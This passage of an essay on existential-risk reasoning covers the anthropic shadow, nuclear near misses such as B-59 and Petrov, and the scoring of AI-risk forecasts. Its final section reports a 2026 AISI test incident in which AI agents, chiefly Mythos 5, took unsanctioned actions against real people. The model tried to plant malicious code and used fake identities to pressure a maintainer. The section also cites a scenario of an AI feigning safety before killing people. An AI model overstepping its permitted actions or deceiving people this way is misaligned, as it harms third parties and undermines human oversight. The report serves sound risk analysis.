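Thomas develops the same criticism in more detail. In his model, Jack is the latest in a long line of Earthlings, one per generation. Before each generation a supervolcano may erupt, and each eruption may end all life on Earth. Jack knows how deadly eruptions are but not how often they occur, so he counts the ones in the geological record. Jill studies the same record from Mars, where she is in no danger.

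If life on Earth had ended, Jill would still have been there to find out, so the anthropic shadow does not affect her. She can treat eruptions like tosses of a biased coin. Once she has data on enough generations, she should be confident that the true rate is close to the frequency she observes. Jack has the same evidence about Earth. The main difference is that he also knows he is Jack, which is no more likely at one eruption rate than another. Thomas concludes that they should make the same estimate of the rate.

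He then explains where the factor of 5.5 goes wrong. If Jack knew that the true rate was 1 in 2, he should expect to find an eruption in only about 1 of every 11 past generations, because he is a survivor. But Jack is trying to infer the true rate after finding an eruption in 1 of every 11 generations.

A simplified version of the example shows why the difference matters. Suppose each eruption has a 90 percent chance of ending life, and Jack finds exactly one eruption in 11 generations. He considers only two possible eruption rates per generation, 1 in 2 and 1 in 11.

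| | If the rate is 1 in 2 | If the rate is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that life survives 11 generations | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% |
| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The argument for the anthropic shadow uses only the second row. Among survivors, a record with one eruption is about four times as likely at a rate of 1 in 2 as at the lower rate. But the first row favors the lower rate by about 280 to 1, because life would almost never last 11 generations at the higher rate. Together, the two rows favor the lower rate by about 72 to 1. If Jack had ignored his survival and treated the record as 11 coin tosses with one head, he would also have got 72 to 1.

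Thomas classes the mistake as a form of base-rate neglect. In the standard example, a doctor sees a negative test result and forgets how likely the disease was to begin with. Here, people forget that a planet where life has lasted so long was probably fairly safe.

Still, a risk can be above zero even if it has never materialized. After 1,000 tails in a row, Laplace's rule still gives a slight chance of heads. The same caution applies to eruptions, regardless of whether anyone would have survived them.

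Thomas acknowledges that one step is controversial. Eruptions affect how many people ever live, and some philosophers think we should reason as if each of us were picked at random from everyone who ever exists. On that view, finding that you are a particular early person is evidence for histories with few people. This leads to the doomsday argument that humanity will probably end sooner than the other evidence suggests. Thomas would rather keep ordinary reasoning about chance separate from such questions, because otherwise how we should judge a coin toss could depend on how many people will live as a result of it.

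### Attempts to rescue the shadow

Rose (2024) shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in a post also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. In the discussion, Will Howard objected that people who treat their own survival as evidence of safety will make bad decisions. He imagined a game in which each player has a jar and repeatedly draws a ball from it, puts it back, and dies if it is red. After many rounds, the survivors can choose between drawing once more and accepting a fixed 10 percent risk of death. They have seen only green balls, so all of them will choose to draw, even those with a dangerous jar. Howard thought they would do better to keep their initial beliefs about their jars.

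He then simulated the game, found that learning from the green balls was the better strategy, and withdrew the objection. Learning works better because most survivors have safer jars. Suppose half the jars contain 1 percent red balls and the other half 20 percent. After ten rounds, about 90 percent of the players with safer jars are still alive, compared with 11 percent of the others, so 89 percent of the survivors have a safer jar. If they draw again, their average risk of death is about 3 percent. A survivor who sticks with the initial estimate will put that risk at 10.5 percent and choose the fixed 10 percent instead, which is more than three times the actual average risk of drawing again.

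Crisford did find a way to restore the shadow, but it requires two assumptions. The first is that a very large number of planets have life. Observers would then almost certainly exist somewhere whatever the catastrophe rate, so their existence would no longer be evidence of a low rate. The second is that we should think of ourselves as chosen at random from only the observers who live at the same point in their planet's history as we do.

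Crisford finds the first assumption reasonable but the second arbitrary. "The same point" might mean 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began, or 100,000 years after the first language. If the group also includes observers from other periods, the cancellation returns, and so does the doomsday argument. Bostrom rejected the doomsday argument in an earlier book, *Anthropic Bias*, because it depended too heavily on which observers people chose to include.

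Scott Alexander was more sympathetic to this version in the comments on Rose's post. He thought there probably are many planets with life, and that this kind of reasoning might require strange assumptions about which observers to count. Another commenter, Trammell, replied that nobody seemed to have defended the principle the shadow would need, and that it would probably have stranger implications than the established principles. Someone with unusual views on this disputed question may therefore still accept the shadow, but that is too little to justify setting aside the historical record.

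The failed prophecies are therefore evidence, and we can be confident that doomsday preachers' predictions are unreliable. If 20 independent prophecies of the end of the world had each had an even chance of coming true, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving them all.

### Which risks long survival can rule out

Even if the anthropic shadow were real, it would hide only events that leave no observers. It could not excuse Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation, because billions of people would have lived through the famines. Nor could it explain why computers mostly kept working on 1 January 2000. People would also have noticed if most of the other predictions on the usual lists had come true.

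Our long survival suggests that natural risks to the whole species are low. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculate from this that the chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000.

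They modeled four ways in which early humans might have developed the ability to study their own past, to see how much an observation selection effect could bias the record. If this ability arose through a single chance event, the bias would loosen their limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two, even if the event was extremely unlikely. With a high extinction rate, the few species that survived to develop science would mostly have done so very early, and would look back on a much shorter history than ours. The bias becomes severe only if the ability must take a long and nearly fixed time to develop, which they consider implausible.

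Thomas thinks they did not need to make this exception. Even if science always takes 200,000 years to develop, a species that lasts that long probably has a low extinction rate. He makes the same criticism of Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation. Because Tegmark and Bostrom avoided any direct appeal to our survival, they could say with 95 percent confidence only that cosmic catastrophes are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Taking our survival at face value raises that figure to 4.5 billion years.

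These limits apply only to dangers that have been present throughout the period and have not grown. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they cannot give a similar guarantee for risks our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear or biological warfare. The limits may be too optimistic even for old dangers. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a warning by the risk researcher Seth Baum that familiar natural threats could interact with weaknesses in modern civilization that earlier humans did not have.

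A long record can sometimes put a limit on the risk from a new technology, as it did for the Brookhaven accelerator. The laboratory's safety report estimated that if the accelerator's collisions could cause a disaster, cosmic rays would cause it at least 1,000 times as often. From this, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that the risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion per year. This worked only because equivalent collisions had been happening in nature for billions of years. They add that their limits do not in general cover disasters that are possible only once people develop a certain technology. AI has no counterpart to the cosmic rays, so humanity's 200,000 years of survival put no comparable limit on its risk.

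## Nuclear war: what survival and close calls show

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) relies on a much shorter record, the decades since 1945. He compares the claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity in the next decade with older forecasts of ruin. Soon after the Second World War, the American diplomat Joseph Grew was certain that war with the Soviet Union would come. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international politics, predicted that nuclear war would come and that nobody could prevent it, because the international system was "simply too unstable to survive for long".

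Mueller answers that the system proved quite stable. The Cold War, the Soviet occupation of eastern Europe and the division of Germany all ended with hardly a shot fired. He agrees with a New York Times editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. He also complains that, while Morgenthau's certainty damaged his credibility as the years passed, today's forecasters who give AI a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity can look back on a quiet decade and claim that they were "90 percent right".

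### How much a quiet record can rule out

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so at least two states have had nuclear weapons for 77 years without a nuclear war. If the risk of nuclear war is the same every year, the chance of going 77 years without one is (1 − yearly risk)^77.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of no war in 77 years |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 93% |

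Survival is strong evidence against a 5 percent annual risk of nuclear war. But it does little to distinguish a 1 percent risk from a 0.1 percent risk, because so many years without nuclear war are only twice as likely at the lower rate. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely should now be 67 percent confident in the lower one. Reaching 95 percent confidence would take about 325 years without nuclear war in total.

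This is enough to refute Morgenthau. Even if the yearly risk had been only 10 percent, which is far from certainty, the chance of 47 years without nuclear war after his forecast would have been less than 1 percent. But Mueller's "quite stable" could describe either of the lower rates, and the chance of a nuclear war in the next 50 years is about 40 percent at the higher of the two and 5 percent at the lower.

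The real risk has surely varied from year to year. If there had been a one-in-three chance of nuclear war in October 1962 and no chance at any other time, the chance of avoiding one altogether would still have been 67 percent.

### Scoring a 10 percent forecast

Similar arithmetic applies to Mueller's complaint. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the 10 percent forecast is right and that AI poses no risk at all. As in the Y2K example, a quiet decade should then lower their belief in the forecast only from 50 percent to about 47 percent. Mueller may find that frustrating, but the difficulty comes from the limits of the evidence, since a forecaster who believes the chance is 10 percent can't honestly give another number.

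The forecaster also couldn't fairly claim to have been 90 percent right. The Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. After a quiet decade, the skeptic's forecast of 0.1 percent would score 0.000001, slightly better than the 0.01 for a forecast of 10 percent. A forecast of 90 percent would score 0.81. If the catastrophe happened, nobody would be left to compute the scores, so skeptics will be ahead whenever anyone checks, whatever the true risk was.

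Mueller's complaint is fairer when a forecast has no deadline. Pinker notes that Scott Alexander gives no date for his odds of extinction, so a decade without catastrophe could not show that he was wrong. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, lists similar figures from others, including 10 to 20 percent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Gunitsky objects that there are no past cases from which to calculate such odds, so they express only how confident each person feels. Other evidence can still change that confidence, and for nuclear war the most useful evidence may be near misses.

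### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines carrying nuclear torpedoes left port for Cuba. On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to signal that it should surface. The US government had told the Soviet government about this signal, but the Soviet government had not told the submarine crews.

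In the popular version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, talked him out of it. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". The Archive is a Washington group that publishes declassified documents.

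Arkhipov's own account is much more guarded. The National Security Archive (2022) translated his only known public statement, a talk he gave in Moscow in 1997. He says B-59 surfaced at night because its batteries had run down. Planes flew 20 to 30 meters above the conning tower, searchlights blinded Savitsky, and automatic cannons fired more than 300 shells. Arkhipov says only that Savitsky could have ordered an emergency dive, and that once the submarine was underwater, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at it or around it. He mentions neither the nuclear torpedo nor his own role.

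Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a fuller version in 2012. He said that Savitsky panicked, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer and his equipment blocked his way down the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signaling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

But Ketov was not aboard. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept unit on B-59, also described the order, but he did not witness the exchange on the conning tower. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, draws on Orlov for a different sequence. In this version, Savitsky wanted to fire while depth charges were exploding around the submerged submarine, and Arkhipov persuaded him, before it surfaced, to wait for instructions.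 The study also reports three nuclear torpedoes on each submarine, while the National Security Archive reports one. American deck logs confirm the depth charges and the surfacing, but the sailors who wrote them could not know what Savitsky had ordered.

### Petrov's false alarm

On the night of 25 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering a supervisor's shift at the control center for the Soviet early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov later told interviewers that five seemed far too few for a first strike. Ground radar showed no sign of an attack, according to Russia Matters, a Harvard project. He reported a false alarm to his superiors and waited 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. A satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as missile launches,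 and programmers later rewrote the software to filter out such signals.

Petrov plainly made the right call under great pressure, but specialists dispute that he prevented a war. Some argue that the Soviet Union planned to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever survived. In the popular version, it would have launched its missiles as soon as its leaders believed a warning. By the specialists' account, at least three more levels of command would have assessed the alarm, and even if they had all believed it, they would at most have issued a preliminary order to make retaliation possible. No missile would have left its silo before nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory. Still, neither Petrov nor anyone else could know what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack.

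### Thirteen close calls

Lewis and colleagues counted 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002, and the cases vary widely. In June 1980 a phone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, with news of 220 Soviet missiles, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. He was a minute from telling the president when he learned in a third call that no other warning system had detected any missiles. A faulty computer chip had caused the alarm. The 1973 case involved no false alarm. According to an aide's later account, the Israeli defense minister proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration during a war, and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused.

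The total depends on what counts as a near miss. Lewis and colleagues left out accidents with nuclear weapons and the Berlin crisis of 1961, the latter because they thought it was driven more by deliberate maneuvering than by misperception. They warn that their list could be complete or could include only a small part of the total. Governments have reasons to hide such incidents, those that disclose more look worse by comparison, and little is public about China or North Korea.

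To estimate risk from the count, we also need the chance that each incident would have led to war. If each had carried a 50 percent risk, the chance of getting through all 13 would have been about 1 in 8,000, so the typical incident was not that close to war. But the chance would have been 25 percent if each carried a 10 percent risk, and 88 percent if each carried a 1 percent risk. Spread over 77 years, those per-incident risks come to about 1.7 percent and 0.17 percent a year. The count therefore leaves us about as uncertain of the yearly risk as the years without nuclear war did.

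### Luck or caution

Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, because individuals repeatedly prevented disaster, often by ignoring protocol. In November 1962 Gervase Cowell, who headed the British intelligence station in Moscow, received the telephone signal that the spy Oleg Penkovsky was supposed to give if a Soviet attack was imminent. Cowell was meant to alert London and Washington, but he did nothing because he guessed correctly that the Soviets had arrested Penkovsky and learned his code.

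Pinker draws a more hopeful lesson from the same decades. The world survived Cold War brinkmanship and Stalin and Mao, whom he calls half-mad despots with nuclear weapons, and it has since cut nuclear arsenals by 85 percent. To reduce the remaining danger, he suggests taking forces off high alert and verifiably cutting arsenals further. Mueller sees even less to fear. He argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the stability of the postwar world. If the great powers had little wish to fight each other anyway, people judging a false alarm would have started with a strong presumption that nobody was attacking.

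The main disagreement is whether other people in the same positions would have acted differently. A Soviet naval officer, a British spy and an Israeli prime minister all chose restraint, which suggests that reluctance to start a nuclear war is common. If it were rare, 13 incidents would probably not all have ended well. On this point the record supports Pinker and Mueller. However, if Ketov is right about the stairway on B-59, the outcome there depended partly on luck, because a signaling officer happened to be in the way. Safeguards also failed more than once. The June 1980 alarm came less than seven months after somebody mistakenly fed a simulated Soviet attack into the American warning system.

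Even if caution prevented nuclear war, people were cautious partly because they feared it. Mueller's example of society restraining a dangerous innovation is therefore a reason to take warnings seriously, at least when people can act on them.

### Near misses and the anthropic shadow

Near misses also provide a check on the anthropic shadow, because they leave people alive to count them. This check would work even if Thomas were wrong that survivors can take their record at face value. Suppose that one serious incident in ten leads to nuclear war. A 5 percent yearly risk of war would then produce about 35 near misses in 77 years, while a 0.1 percent risk would on average produce fewer than one. Survivors could tell these risks apart even if they had avoided war only by luck.

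A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* thought the anthropic shadow was a weak argument when applied to asteroids, supervolcanoes and arguably nuclear weapons, because scientists know of few, if any, near misses with total extinction.

The check works only if most dangerous incidents end without catastrophe. If nine in ten led to war, a 1 percent yearly risk of war would probably produce no near misses in 77 years.

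Experts also disagree about whether a nuclear war would end civilization. Lewis and colleagues cite research suggesting that smoke from even a limited war could block enough sunlight to put two billion people at risk of starvation, but they call the extreme scenario of nuclear winter controversial. If billions of people would survive, the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is ordinary evidence about how often such wars happen, whether or not there is an anthropic shadow. But the 13 incidents would then be near misses for a terrible war, not an existential catastrophe.

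### Has AI had a near miss?

The best-documented candidate is an incident in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its staff had given AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the internet. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. The behavior began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm.

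Like some of the nuclear cases, this one depended on alert individuals. AISI writes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several instances, and that the outcome depended on human vigilance where no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. But the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. The agents did not try to break out of their test environment, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to treat the task as unsolvable by the intended route.

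It was also unclear whether the model knew its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

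An incident is a near miss for catastrophe if little else had to go wrong for the catastrophe to happen. If B-59 had fired a nuclear torpedo at an American destroyer, it would have taken only a few more decisions by frightened leaders to start a nuclear war. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, the result would probably have been a security breach, perhaps a serious one, that people could have repaired, so that incident was a near miss for a cyberattack. To come close to causing an existential catastrophe, the agents would also have needed the means to kill on a vast scale or take lasting control, and the ability to stop anyone from shutting them down. They showed no sign of either.

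The incident is still evidence about one step in the argument for AI risk. Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone. It did so as a by-product of pursuing a task, and AISI notes that this kind of deception had been largely theoretical until recently. The incident is much weaker evidence about the later steps between deceiving a software maintainer and defeating humanity.

The apparent absence of a closer call is only mildly reassuring. Capable AI agents are new, and even if the yearly risk of catastrophe were 10 percent, there would be a 73 percent chance of three years without one. Some of the feared scenarios would also produce few near misses. In the *AI 2027* ending that Pinker quotes, the AI waits to kill people until they believe they have made it safe. A quiet record would be at most weak evidence against such a danger, and no evidence for it.
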